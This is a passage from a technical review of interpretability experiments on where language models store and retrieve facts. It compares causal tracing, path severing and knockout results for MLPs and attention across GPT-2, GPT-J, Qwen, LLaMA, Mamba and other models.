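Repair could still occur in three places after attention is severed: the MLPs at "le", the normalisation, and every module at the later tokens. If these offset 70% of a 3-point attention effect, the curve would drop by only 0.9 points, which could be hard to see in an average over 501 facts. The 70% figure comes from the final token of a different model, in an otherwise clean run, so it is only a rough guide.

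Repair alone is unlikely to explain why the two severed curves differ so much. It could also soften the effect of severing the MLPs, yet that effect is still large. To explain the difference, repair would have to work much better for attention than for MLPs, which the severing experiment does not test.

One way to check whether the MLPs at "le" compensate for severed attention is to save their outputs from the ordinary restored run, then sever attention while holding the MLPs at those saved values. If the answer becomes less likely than with attention severing alone, the MLPs had been compensating. Holding them fixed also leaves out any effect that attention has through the MLPs, so this test can supplement the usual severing test but not replace it.

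### The claim that the flat curve supports

In the MEMIT paper, Meng and colleagues write that the result suggests attention does not "play a decisive mediating role in knowledge recall at the last subject token", which is a narrower claim than that attention does not matter. They explain GPT-J's early attention effect as the gathering of the subject's name, and the question is what retrieves the fact afterwards.

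Severing is a suitable test of that claim. If the state at "le" already represented the whole name, and a later attention head there turned the name into "Seattle" by attending to "le" itself, freezing that head would lower the curve. The last bracket of the formula covers this case. Freezing would also lower the curve if a head needed the repaired vector to attend to the right place in the noisy name. A flat curve is evidence against both possibilities, subject to the doubts about noise and repair. The MLP result is a control, because it shows that freezing a module type at this token can have a large effect.

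The test keeps the earlier name tokens noisy, so it shows only that the recovered part of the answer does not depend on attention at "le" after gathering. It does not measure anything that attention would add in a normal run, where those tokens are clean.

### Restoring the whole name

The experimenter can give attention clean vectors to read by restoring every token of the name after layer $l$, while severing attention at "le" as before. Freezing the attention modules above layer $l$ then prevents "le" from receiving the information they would have collected from those vectors.

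The difference is clearest if attention in the six-layer model collects the name in layer 3 instead of layer 1. The MLPs in layers 3, 4 and 5 again supply 2, 3 and 1 units. Layer 0 stands for the embeddings.

| Restored after layer | Only "le", unsevered | Only "le", attention severed | Whole name, unsevered | Whole name, attention severed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
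| 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

With only "le" restored, the gap for attention is zero at every layer. With the whole name restored, the gap is 6 until layer 3 and then drops to zero, which correctly identifies the layer where attention has its effect. In a real model, the final token could also attend directly to the clean "Space" and "Need", so a small gap might mean only that the model has another route. Blocking attention from later tokens to those two would remove that route.

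*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a similar experiment on the diffusion model LLaDA-8B, but it restores the subject tokens through either the attention outputs or the MLP outputs without severing either path. Restoring the MLP outputs in layers 0 to 8 scored 0.917 on the paper's measure, compared with 0.967 for the MLP outputs of all layers. Restoring attention outputs never scored above 0.389, and when single layers were restored, nearly all of attention's effect came from layer 0. This fits the idea that attention gathers the name very early. However, a clean MLP output may already reflect earlier attention, so the high MLP score does not show that the model could recall the fact without attention.

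### Severing at the final token

Here the experimenter restores "le" and freezes attention at "downtown". Freezing every layer would always give zero effect, so the experimenter freezes a few neighbouring layers at a time and moves this window up the model to find where information passes from "le" to "downtown".

Freezing the attention outputs at "downtown" to their corrupted values keeps the information they carry from "is" and "in". Setting them to zero would remove this along with the information about the subject. Cutting only the attention link from "downtown" to "le" is more precise.

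### Damaging a clean run

Causal tracing and severing both start from a damaged run. The experimenter can also start from a clean run and replace one module's output with its value from the corrupted run. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first approach denoising and the second noising, and they stress that one is not the mirror image of the other. They explain the difference with two small circuits in which a component C depends on A and B:

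| Circuit | Restoring A or B alone in a damaged run | Damaging A or B alone in a clean run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C needs both A and B | No effect | Output breaks |
| C needs either A or B | Output recovers | No effect |

When a model gathers a name and then looks up its properties, the answer needs both steps. Damaging attention outputs at "le" in a clean run would therefore detect the gathering, and in the original six-layer model it would identify layer 1. However, self-repair can hide damage to a single module, because a backup can compensate for it. Testing windows of layers as well as single layers would reduce this risk.

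Probability is also a poor measure when the clean run is very confident, because even a sizeable change in the right answer's score (its logit) barely changes its probability. Zhang and Nanda, and later Heimersheim and Nanda, recommend the logit difference instead, which is the right answer's score minus that of a chosen wrong answer.

That choice also affects which tokens look important. Zhang and Nanda restored windows of five MLP layers at each token in GPT-2 XL and added up the effects over all layers. They then divided the total for the last subject token by the total for the middle tokens of the subject:

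| Corruption | Measured by probability | Measured by logit difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replacing the subject with another | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Adding noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With noise and the logit difference, the middle tokens mattered more than the last one. Attention at "le" would gather the name from these tokens, which the original experiment leaves noisy. Zhang and Nanda compared only ways of restoring a damaged run and left the comparison with damaging a clean run to future work. Heimersheim and Nanda later advised starting with whole hidden states, then moving to smaller components, and using path patching last to test which components interact. For attention at "le", this would mean finding the layers where damaging a clean run matters before deciding which paths to sever.

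## What did later severing experiments find?

Choe and colleagues repeated the severing experiment on 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families, using 100 facts from CounterFact that the models complete correctly. In every family, severing the early MLPs at the last subject token removed much of the AIE, as it had in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. In the Qwen-based models, restoring the outputs of the earliest attention layers brought back more of the answer than restoring MLP outputs did, yet severing attention barely lowered the AIE. Choe and colleagues concluded that severing understates the role of attention. Their data are also consistent with another explanation, and experiments on other kinds of prompts, some of which do produce an attention gap, help decide between the two.

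### Severing in the Qwen-based models

The original procedure freezes one module type at every layer above the restored state. Choe and colleagues froze selected layers instead. They began with layers 0 to 15, where restoration had worked best, and extended the range to all layers in an appendix. They then picked out the layers that mattered most with the help of the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that economists apply to incomes. For a module type whose layers have effects $x_1, \dots, x_L$, it is

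$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |x_i - x_j|}{2L \sum_i x_i}$$

$G$ is 0 if every layer has the same effect. If one layer of a 28-layer model has the whole effect, $G$ is 27/28, or 0.96. $G$ for attention was high in Qwen-2.5-1.5B and in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained further on the output of its R1 model. In both, the fourth layer dominated. In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, the effects were spread more evenly over the layers.

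Finally, they severed only the most concentrated layers and recorded how far the AIE fell:

| Model | Drop in AIE, MLPs severed | Drop in AIE, attention severed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 XL | 69.52% | 31.32% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 89.40% | 10.82% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 83.55% | 8.25% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 83.60% | −0.14% |

The negative figure means that severing attention raised the AIE very slightly.

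The largest attention drop is in GPT-2 XL, the model in which Meng and colleagues saw no transition when they severed attention. The two results need not conflict, because 100 facts give only a rough estimate. With the same assumed spread and correlation that gave an interval of ±0.6 points around a gap for 1,000 facts, the interval for 100 facts is about ±1.8 points, or ±22% of an AIE of 8 points. The true drop in GPT-2 XL could then be between about 10% and 50%, and the other three attention drops could be zero. The MLP drops are much too large for sampling error to explain.

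The position of the frozen layer also matters. Freezing attention in the fourth layer can only change the effect of restoring states below that layer. Severing therefore has few chances to detect an attention layer this close to the bottom of the model, even if that layer is important in a normal run.

### The knockout test

To check severing against another method, Choe and colleagues adapted a knockout experiment by Geva and colleagues. In an otherwise normal run, they set one module type's outputs at the last subject token to zero in a window of five consecutive layers, and moved this window up the model. For each window, they counted how many of the model's 50 most likely tokens were related to the subject.

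The related words came from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, which a search algorithm retrieved. The experimenters removed common words and word fragments. A token counted as a match if Sentence-BERT, a separate language model that compares meanings, gave it a similarity of at least 0.7 to any remaining word. For example, "fight" matches "combat", at 0.71, but "cinema" does not match "movie", at 0.68. The objects rate is the percentage of the 50 tokens that match. Geva and colleagues had required exact matches, which Choe and colleagues considered unfair to larger models that express the same idea in different words.

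Removing the early MLPs substantially lowered the objects rate in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B. In the Qwen-based models, removing early attention also lowered it substantially. From these results, the paper concluded that Qwen-based models store a large share of their facts in early attention layers, and that the knockout is a more reliable test of attention than severing.

The objects rate does not measure whether the model gives the right answer. For the Space Needle, "Seattle", "tower" and "observation" could all count equally. A model that recognised the name but had lost its location might still score well, while one that failed to recognise the name would not. A fall in the objects rate is therefore a sign that the model has lost track of the subject at some stage, from reading the name to recalling facts about it.

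Another difference is that the knockout starts from a clean run, in which attention at "le" can read intact vectors for "Space" and "Need", while in a severed run those vectors are noisy. If early attention assembles the name, a knockout should have a large effect and severing should have almost none.

Zeroing a module's output removes information, but it also gives later layers misleading input, which caused most of the damage in Li and Janson's comparison. Zeroing the attention output in five neighbouring layers could push the representation at "le" even further from anything the model saw in training. This may explain part of the fall in the objects rate, but the experiment has no control to separate this effect from the loss of information.

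Park and Jo's knockout experiment is easier to compare with tracing because it measures the answer itself. They set the MLP outputs at the last subject token to zero in windows of ten layers and recorded how far the log-probability of the correct answer fell. It fell most in the layers where restoration had helped most, with a rank correlation of 0.95 in LLaDA and 0.98 in Dream, both diffusion models. Park and Jo zeroed only MLPs. A similar knockout of early attention in Qwen, scored by the answer's probability, would show whether the objects rate or the severing result is the better guide there.

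### Does early attention in Qwen store facts?

All three of the results for Qwen could come from a model that stores nothing in attention. In the invented six-layer model, attention in layer 1 collects the name at "le", and the MLPs in layers 3, 4 and 5 supply the 6 units of the answer. Suppose the MLPs can recognise the name from the collected part alone. The same tests on early attention then give the same pattern:

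| Test at the last subject token | Six-layer model | Qwen-based models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restore early attention outputs in a damaged run | All 6 units return | Large effect |
| Restore the hidden state and sever attention | Nothing lost | Little lost |
| Set early attention outputs to zero in a clean run | All 6 units lost | Large fall in the objects rate |

The drops from severing MLPs favor this explanation. If attention in the fourth layer of Qwen-2.5-1.5B had added the answer itself, a state restored above that layer would already contain it, and severing the remaining MLPs should have had little effect. Instead, it removed about 84% of the AIE. This argument is inconclusive, because attention might add the answer in a form that later tokens can use only after MLPs have processed it.

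Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Knowledge Updates*, found a similar early attention effect in the larger Qwen2.5-7B, using 1,000 prompts and restoring module outputs without severing anything. The attention effect was strongest in about layers 1 to 5 and faded quickly above them, whether they measured probability or logit difference. The MLP effect was strongest in the middle layers. They infer that attention modules act as a memory for facts, and they built an editing method that changes both module types. However, the attention effect appeared at the middle tokens of the subject as well as the last one. Attention at "Need" can only draw on the tokens up to "Need", not the complete name, so an effect there is easier to explain if attention is assembling the name piece by piece.

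The measured size of the effect in Qwen also varies between studies. Park and Jo found that MLPs made the main contribution in the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and early attention made a secondary one. They restored windows of ten layers and, for each fact, expressed the effect as a share of what the noise had removed. Early attention also made a secondary contribution in Dream, a model initialized from Qwen's weights.

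### Subjects with a single token

Choe and colleagues tested the name-gathering explanation themselves. If early attention in Qwen matters because it joins the parts of a name, it should matter less when the name has only one part. They rewrote CounterFact prompts into 100 sentences with single-token subjects and repeated the restoration experiment on their four main models. GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B still showed their main effects in early MLPs, and the Qwen-based models still showed stronger effects in early attention than the GPT models did. They concluded that the dependence on early attention is a property of the model, not a side effect of long names.

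This is the best evidence against the idea that early attention in Qwen only assembles names. It does not establish that attention stores facts there, because an attention module also reads the token it writes to. When the subject is one token, the clean attention output depends largely on that token's own clean vector. Restoring that output therefore adds a transformed copy of the subject's identity to the vector that the noise damaged. Later MLPs might identify the subject from this copy and supply the fact themselves.

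Single-token subjects would also make severing a fairer test of attention. The tokens before the subject are all clean, so once the subject token's state is restored, attention there reads only clean states. Freezing the attention outputs above the restored layer would remove everything they normally contribute at that token, including anything they add by reading the token itself. If early attention in Qwen held the facts, severing attention after restoring the embedding should greatly reduce the restoration effect. Choe and colleagues report only restoration effects for these prompts.

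In all four models, the token directly after the subject had a larger effect with short names than with long ones. Choe and colleagues suggest that a single token gives the model too few positions to accumulate information about the subject, so recall continues at the next word. If so, an experiment that severs paths only at the subject token could miss part of the process.

### Exceptions within the model families

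The contrast between model families is less consistent across all 17 models than across the four main ones. In GPT-2 Large, restoring early attention had a strong effect, unlike in the other GPT-2 models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave inconsistent knockout results. In the 14-billion-parameter version, removing either early attention or early MLPs lowered the objects rate.

LLaMA-3.2-3B fits least well with the claim that knockouts are the better test. Restoration found no clear attention effect at the last subject token, but removing early attention in the knockout clearly lowered the objects rate. The knockout supports restoration over severing in Qwen, but in LLaMA-3.2-3B it contradicts restoration too.

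The number of layers does not explain the exceptions. Meng and colleagues had suggested that attention might have to gather the name faster in models with fewer layers than GPT-2 XL, which would give it a larger early effect. But GPT-2 Small (12 layers), GPT-2 Medium (24) and LLaMA-3.2-3B (28) showed no clear early attention effect under restoration. Choe and colleagues also compared MLP width, number of attention heads, attention type and vocabulary size, and none of these separated the two groups. For example, recall centred on early attention in both Qwen-2.5-1.5B, which has 336 heads in total, and Qwen-2.5-14B, which has 1,920, but on early MLPs in GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200.

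The pattern seems to follow the weights a model starts from. DeepSeek trained some of its smaller models from Qwen and others from LLaMA. The Qwen-based ones showed an early attention effect under restoration, and the LLaMA-based one did not. Dream's resemblance to Qwen fits this, even though Dream generates text differently. The effect therefore more likely comes from something in Qwen's original training or design than from later training, but nobody has identified it.

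### Other names instead of noise: Pythia and Mamba

All of these severing runs used noise, which may disrupt attention in ways that restoring one token does not undo. Sen Sharma and colleagues avoided the problem by swapping the subject for another one. They used 400 facts from six relations, such as the sport an athlete plays or the city where a company has its headquarters. Each replacement subject came from the same relation but had a different answer. They measured the fraction of the lost probability that each restored state recovered, where 1 means complete recovery.

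The experiments mainly used Mamba-2.8b, with Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of about the same size, for comparison. In both models, one run restored a clean state and froze later modules at the last subject token, and a separate run did both at the final token. The run at the final token tests whether a clean state there still needs later modules at that token to respond, but it does not show which modules carried information from the subject.

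"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba" plots the severed curves for Pythia but discusses them mainly in contrast with Mamba. It reports that Mamba does not divide recall at the early site between its components as cleanly as transformers do. This implies that the difference between MLPs and attention was still visible in Pythia without noise, which weakens the suspicion that noise created it in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. However, with swapped subjects, the frozen outputs support a specific competing answer, which may enlarge the MLP gap.

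Each layer of Mamba combines a component that brings in information from earlier tokens, much as attention does, with a gate that depends only on the current token. A final matrix turns the combination into the layer's output. At the last subject token, freezing the component, the gate or the whole output substantially lowered recovery for states restored before about layer 27. Freezing the whole output lowered it most, followed by the gate and then the component that uses earlier tokens. The whole output contains the other two, so freezing it had to lower recovery at least roughly as much as freezing either one.

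Restoring states at the final token had almost no effect up to layer 46 and then recovered the answer completely. Freezing the whole output or the component that reads earlier tokens reduced this recovery in layers 47 to 50. So the next few layers still had to process the answer-relevant information after it reached the final token. Mamba also switched from one token to the other more abruptly than Pythia did.

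### Commonsense judgements

The same procedure can test content that has no single right answer. A prompt that asks for an apple's colour is a poor test, because an apple can be green or red. *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (Gupta, Mondal and colleagues, 2023) instead used GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL to classify short statements as plausible or implausible. For example, "Soil absorbs oil" is true, and a statement about a tree kicking a ball is false.

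Later severing experiments found that causal tracing only works on a model that can do the task, because it measures how far the model recovers a correct answer. Before fine-tuning, GPT-2 XL was 51.30% accurate on one dataset and 51.87% on another, barely better than guessing, and its traces had no clear pattern. After fine-tuning, its accuracy rose to 77.12% and 73.96%, and its traces showed distinct sites.

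Gupta and colleagues then damaged the subject, the verb or the object in turn and severed each module type at the last damaged token. Severing the MLPs produced a clear gap between the severed and unsevered effects in the early layers, and they mention no comparable gap for attention. In GPT-2 XL, the AIE peaked at layer 5 when they damaged the subject or the verb and at layer 12 for the object, compared with layer 15 for facts. Fine-tuning may have created some of this pattern, since the original model could not do the task.

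The MLP gap at the subject shows that such a gap can come from MLPs that prepare an answer, as well as from MLPs that supply one. Attention carries information only forwards, so the MLPs at "tree" have no access to "kick" or "ball" and cannot retrieve the fact that trees do not kick balls. At most they add properties of trees, which later tokens can combine with the rest of the sentence.

Their edits again show that traces only loosely predict the best layers to edit. For the object token in GPT-2 XL, the trace peaked at layer 12, but editing layers 3 to 5 worked best on the first dataset. They had included those layers in the search because the severed plot showed a small extra peak in the lowest layers.

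They also traced the models after correcting their mistakes. The highest AIE at the last verb token was 0.468 in the version corrected by editing MLPs at the verb and 0.200 in a version corrected by ordinary fine-tuning. The two figures cover different sets of statements, because each includes only those that its method corrected. Still, this is a rare case in which the experimenters know that particular MLP weights contain the relevant information, because they put it there, and tracing found a stronger effect at the verb token in the edited model.

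### Damaged relation words

The original experiment added noise to the subject and left the rest of the prompt intact. *Assessing Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Relation Perspective* instead added noise to the words that express the relation, such as "is in downtown", and severed paths at the last noisy token. It tested GPT-2 XL on 1,207 statements from the collection that Meng and colleagues had traced. The MLP gap again appeared in the early and middle layers. Unlike in the subject experiments, severing attention also made a marked difference, in layers 10 to 20.

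The location of the severed token may explain this. In "The Space Needle is in downtown", the last relation word is also the final token, where the model produces the answer. Attention there has to fetch information about the subject from "le", the last subject token, as it does in Meng and colleagues' account. The subject is clean in this version, so attention has useful information to read. Freezing attention at its damaged outputs limits it to what it fetched when the relation words were corrupted.

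An attention gap is therefore expected here whether the facts are in MLPs or in attention. The gap is also a useful positive control. It shows that freezing attention outputs can produce a visible gap in GPT-2 XL when clean vectors are available to attention, so the flat curve at the last subject token is not due to a general inability of the method to detect attention.

The description of the experiment doesn't make clear whether the indirect effect measures the probability of the relation or of the object. The formulas use the relation, but an experimenter can only damage relation words that are already in the prompt, and the statements from Meng and colleagues leave out the object at the end. The indirect effect may therefore be on the probability of the object. This affects how to interpret the numbers, but not the argument about which vectors attention can reach.

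The paper uses the attention gap to explain why editing can fail. After ROME changed the relation that GPT-2 XL gives between two named entities, the model favoured the new relation in 99.99% of cases. When a prompt asked for the same fact in the usual order, with the object missing, the model favoured the new answer in only 27.92%. According to the paper, editors such as ROME fail here because they don't change attention weights. The attention gap is weak evidence for this explanation, and a model may treat the two questions as separate tasks that need separate edits.

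Meng and colleagues had tried an intermediate case, with noise that extended beyond the subject. The effects shrank because the model had also partly lost the relation, but the strongest ones stayed at the last subject token, where MLPs still had pronounced effects. The experiment used ordinary tracing, so it does not show what severing would have done.

### Copying from retrieved text

Farahani and Johansson applied severing to ATLAS, a model that receives a question with a retrieved passage and can either copy the answer from the passage or use what it learned in training. They kept only questions that the model answers correctly both with and without a passage, then replaced the answer in the passage with a false one. For "What is the capital of Iran?", the passage might now name Rome. They measured the logarithm of the ratio of the false answer's probability to the true answer's, so a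 rise means that the model relies more on the passage.

Their first experiment traced copying. They ran the unaltered passage, inserted internal states from the run with the false answer, and measured the shift towards that answer. States from the words of the answer, "Rome" in this example, had by far the largest effect. Severing the MLPs reduced this effect substantially, particularly in the middle layers. Severing attention made less difference.

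The second experiment tested how the model decides that a passage is relevant by adding noise to the subject or relation words in the passage, restoring individual states, and measuring how far the model returned to copying. Both MLPs and attention mattered in the early layers for the subject and relation words. Attention became more important for the answer words in later layers.

The difference between the two experiments fits what each task requires. The word "Rome" contains what the model needs to copy, so attention adds little at that token. To judge relevance, the model has to compare the passage with the question, which is intact in both runs. Only attention can bring information from the question to the passage, so freezing it reduces the effect. As with the damaged relation words, attention matters under severing when the token can draw on clean, relevant text elsewhere.

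Some caution is necessary because the procedure differs somewhat from the original. Besides the differences in what they restore and freeze, Farahani and Johansson average over groups of tokens. ATLAS also has an encoder, in which each token can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. The effect of a repair at one token can therefore spread to any other token and return through attention, which is impossible in GPT-2.

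The copying result shows more clearly than any experiment on recall that an MLP gap can appear at a token where the MLPs cannot be the source of the answer. ATLAS cannot have learned from its training data that Rome is the capital of Iran. The false answer comes from the passage, but the model still needs the MLPs at "Rome" to use it. Farahani and Johansson suggest that these MLPs convert the word into a form that the decoder, the part of the model that writes the answer, can read, though severing does not test this.

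## Do accounts that give attention a larger role contradict the result?

Mostly they do not, because they concern a different token. Severing tests what the modules do at the last subject token, "le", while the best-known accounts that give attention a larger role describe the final token, "downtown", where the model produces its answer. These accounts also include an important role for the MLPs at "le", but they differ from Meng and colleagues' account, and from each other, on what attention brings to "downtown" and which modules there turn it into an answer.

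Part of the disagreement follows from the architecture. Attention runs only forwards, so the vectors at "le" are identical, in every layer, in "The Space Needle is in downtown" and "The Space Needle opened in the year". No module at "le" can favour "Seattle" over "1962", because the question comes later. At most, the MLPs there can add both. Meng and colleagues' account allows for this, since in it the MLPs output several properties of the subject. But then either attention selects the right property as it copies, or a later step makes the selection. (In a prompt such as "The capital of France is", the question comes first, and attention at "France" can already read "capital".)

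### What the state at the last subject token contains

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, examined that state in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using about 1,200 CounterFact prompts for each model. They converted it into a ranking of possible next tokens with the matrix that the model normally applies after its last layer. For "Iron Man" in GPT-2 XL, the top tokens at layer 40 include "Marvel", "Avenger", "suit" and "Stark". They also measured the attributes rate, the share of the top 50 tokens related to the subject, on which Choe and colleagues later based their objects rate. At the last subject token, the attributes rate rises through the layers to nearly 50%. The highest rate among the embeddings of the name's tokens averages only 19.3% in GPT-2 XL.

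To find out which modules add these attributes, they ran the knockout experiment that Choe and colleagues adapted, using windows of ten layers. Removing the early MLPs lowered the attributes rate at layer 40 by about 88%, while removing attention lowered it by less than 30%. It is reassuring that this experiment also points to the MLPs, because severing has a different starting point, a damaged run, and a different measure, the probability of a single answer.

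The attention figure is also evidence about how the model assembles the name, which severing cannot measure because the restored state already contains the name. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) describes an idealised case with the prompt about Michael Jordan's sport. One attention head brings "Michael" to "Jordan", the MLPs at "Jordan" combine the two into a representation of the person and add facts about him, and another head carries these facts to the end of the prompt. In this case, recall fails without the first head, even though that head holds no facts. Such a step may matter more than the loss of less than 30% suggests, because attention outside the ten-layer window can still collect the name and a token such as "Jordan" is informative by itself. The attributes rate, like the objects rate, also does not measure whether the model still answers correctly.

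Later tests mostly confirm this step. Park and Jo found the same early site in ordinary and diffusion models with a method that uses gradients instead of restoration. The peak was weaker in the diffusion models, even when they compared facts that both types of model predict with similar confidence, which suggests that diffusion models spread recall over more places. Choe and colleagues found a larger role for early attention in the Qwen-based models, but this could be because attention has to gather the name.

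The clearest exception comes from multilingual models. In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) repeated causal tracing in XGLM and EuroLLM, which are decoder-only models like GPT-2, and in mT5, an encoder-decoder model. EuroLLM and mT5 had an early MLP site at the last subject token, but XGLM had none, even for English prompts. Severing the MLPs there should therefore reduce the causal effect only slightly in XGLM. A large reduction would mean that restoring MLP outputs in short windows can miss a joint effect that freezing all of them detects.

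*Too Late to Recall* (2025) studied LLaVA-style models, which attach an image processor to an existing language model. It reports that the original language models use early MLP and attention layers at the tokens that name an entity, as well as later layers at the final token. In the LLaVA-style models, only the later layers at the final token were active. The paper's hypothesis is that these models recall facts less well because they cannot use the early MLPs of the language model they contain.

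### How the question reaches the final token

The subject's state cannot depend on a question that comes later, so the model must combine the two elsewhere. To find out where, Geva and colleagues blocked individual attention links in clean runs, across all heads in a window of nine layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. They blocked each link by setting the head's comparison score to minus infinity, which makes the attention weight zero.

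Blocking the final token's attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking the final token's attention to the other prompt tokens in earlier layers lowered the probability by 35% to 45%. Geva and colleagues concluded that the final token first receives the relation, "is in downtown", and then uses it to query the subject's state. They acknowledge that blocked information can still reach the final token through other tokens. For example, if attention has already carried information about the Space Needle from "le" to "is" in a lower layer, the final token can get it from "is".

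In the multilingual models, the order was less strict. Fierro and colleagues found that non-subject tokens mattered in both the early and later layers of EuroLLM and mT5, and up to the end in XGLM. They therefore ran a second experiment to separate the relation from the answer. They inserted the final token's state from one prompt, at the same layer, into another prompt with a different subject and relation.

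Suppose the first prompt is "The capital of France is" and the second is "The language spoken in Germany is". The model should say "Paris" if the inserted state contains the answer, and "Berlin" if it contains only the relation, because the subject still comes from the second prompt. Outputs like "Berlin" appeared when the state came from the middle layers, and outputs like "Paris" when it came from later ones. The state for "Germany" can therefore supply a capital in a prompt that asks for a language, which is direct evidence that the subject's state does not determine the answer by itself.

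The same method separated the relation from the language of the answer. In one test, the first prompt was in English and the second asked about another country in another language. Inserting the state from the English prompt at certain layers made the model name the second country's capital in English. In XGLM and EuroLLM, the relation reached the final token before the output language did, while in mT5 both arrived at about the same layers.

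None of this conflicts with the severing result. Meng and colleagues left the words after the subject undamaged, so information about the relation was available in the clean, corrupted, restored and severed runs. Severing therefore doesn't measure how important attention to those words is.

### Heads that extract and heads that add

Geva and colleagues next asked which modules at the final token produce the answer. They decoded each attention output there separately and counted an extraction event when its top token matched the model's final prediction. In GPT-2 XL, at least one attention layer did this for 68.2% of the facts, mostly in the layers where blocking attention to the subject hurt the prediction most. The figure for MLPs was 31.3%.

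| What the final token can attend to | Facts with an extraction event |
| --- | --- |
| All tokens | 68.2% |
| Only itself and the last subject token | 44.4% |
| All tokens except the subject | 30.2% |
| All tokens except the non-subject ones | 31.5% |

Just before these events, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average among the tokens decoded from the subject's state, but it ranked first in the attention output. Geva and colleagues take this as evidence that the heads select the answer rather than pass on a finished one. However, their method decodes the state with the last layer's matrix, while an attention head uses different weights. The state at "le" could encode "Seattle" in a form that the head can read but the last-layer matrix does not pick up. The low rank is therefore evidence against the heads copying a ready-made word, but the MLPs at "le" may still have supplied the fact.

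The 30.2% in the table is surprisingly high for a final token that cannot attend to the subject. Leaked information may explain part of it. *Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) offers another explanation, that some heads raise the right answer's score without using the subject.

They worked mainly with Pythia-2.8b and a small set of hand-written facts, such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". The score of a token at the output is, apart from normalisation, a sum of contributions from every head and MLP at the final token. A head's output is itself a sum over the tokens it reads. The contribution that one head makes to the score of token $o$ by reading token $j$ is therefore

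$$c_j(o) = u_o \cdot \alpha_{Nj}\, V h_j$$

where $N$ is the final token, $\alpha_{Nj}$ the attention weight, $V$ the head's learned matrix and $u_o$ the output vector for $o$. They compared how much each head contributes to the right answer from the subject's tokens and from the relation's tokens, and found four sources:

- Subject heads get more than ten times as much from the subject. They raise attributes of the subject whatever the question is, so one of them still raises "basketball" after "Michael Jordan is from the country of".
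- Relation heads get more than ten times as much from the relation. They raise many countries after "is in the country of", and hardly vary with the subject.
- Mixed heads read both.
- The MLPs at the final token also raise many answers that fit the relation, without favouring the right one.

The right answer scores highest because only the right answer fits both the subject and the question. In an invented example with four candidate tokens, the subject heads add 3 points to "Italy" and "Rome", and the relation heads add 3 points to each country.

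| Contributions | Italy | Rome | Spain | France | Probability of "Italy" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subject heads only | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 48% |
| Relation heads only | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 33% |
| Both | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 87% |

The two sources are reliable only when added together. Relation heads would also explain why the model kept naming cities after noise corrupted the Space Needle's name.

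In the example, if the noise removes the subject heads' contribution, the probability of "Italy" falls from 87% to 33%, or 54 points. Without any relation heads, the same loss would lower it from 48% to 25%, or 23 points. The measured effect of the MLPs at the last subject token therefore depends partly on heads at the final token, which severing leaves intact, so a larger gap in one model's severed curves than in another's may reflect stronger relation heads.

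Chughtai and colleagues caution that the relation's tokens may already contain information about the subject, so a head that reads only "country of" may still be using the subject indirectly. They also note preliminary results suggesting that relation heads vary more with the subject in larger models. Still, the additive view has lasted. In its summary of the field, *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) still describes a subject state that collects information at the last subject token, and adds that several mechanisms combine additively at the end. It also cites work that isolated relation information at the final token and moved it to other prompts, as Fierro and colleagues did between languages.

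### Heads that carry the subject and MLPs that answer

In another account, attention brings the subject's name to the final token, where MLPs convert it into the answer. Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024) developed this account in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, mainly on GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, with 15 countries in 15 wordings of a question about the capital. When they decoded the state at the final token after each layer, the country's name became visible at layer 9 and the capital overtook it at layer 10.

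Two heads, one in each of these layers, attend mostly to the country token. The more strongly they attend to it, the more their output points towards the country's name (correlation 0.77 for one head and 0.90 for the other). Lv and colleagues describe the name as an argument that the heads pass to a function such as "get capital", and they locate most of the function in the layer-10 MLP.

That MLP's output looked unrelated to either word when they decoded it alone. To see what it did, they approximated each MLP's output $m$ by a weighted sum of its layer's head outputs $a_h$ and incoming state $r$, plus an intercept:

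$$m \approx b + \sum_h w_h a_h + w_r r$$

Replacing the real MLP outputs with this approximation barely changed the model's score for the right capital (13.08 against 13.15). For the layer-10 MLP, the part of $b$ in the plane of the output vectors for the country and its capital pointed almost exactly from the country towards the capital, with a cosine similarity of 0.946, where 1 means the same direction. In GPT-2 Large, the corresponding figure was 0.821.

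The result is weaker evidence of stored facts than it appears. Because $b$ is the intercept of a regression, it is the same vector for every prompt in the fit and cannot contain a separate capital for each country. It can turn "France" into "Paris" and "Italy" into "Rome" only if the step from country to capital is similar for all countries. The information about which capital belongs to which country would then have to be in the arrangement of the output vectors or in the other terms of the sum, such as the output of a head that already favours "Paris".

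The most direct later support for this account comes from questions with several answers. In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct to list three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. They kept only lists with three correct answers, leaving more than 100 for each combination of model and topic. Their method decodes what attention obtains from chosen tokens. In the middle layers, attention to the subject mainly raised the score of the subject's own name. It raised the answers' scores only slightly, most clearly for cities. The MLPs at the final token raised the scores of all the answers much more, including those the model had already listed, and later layers then suppressed the repeated ones.

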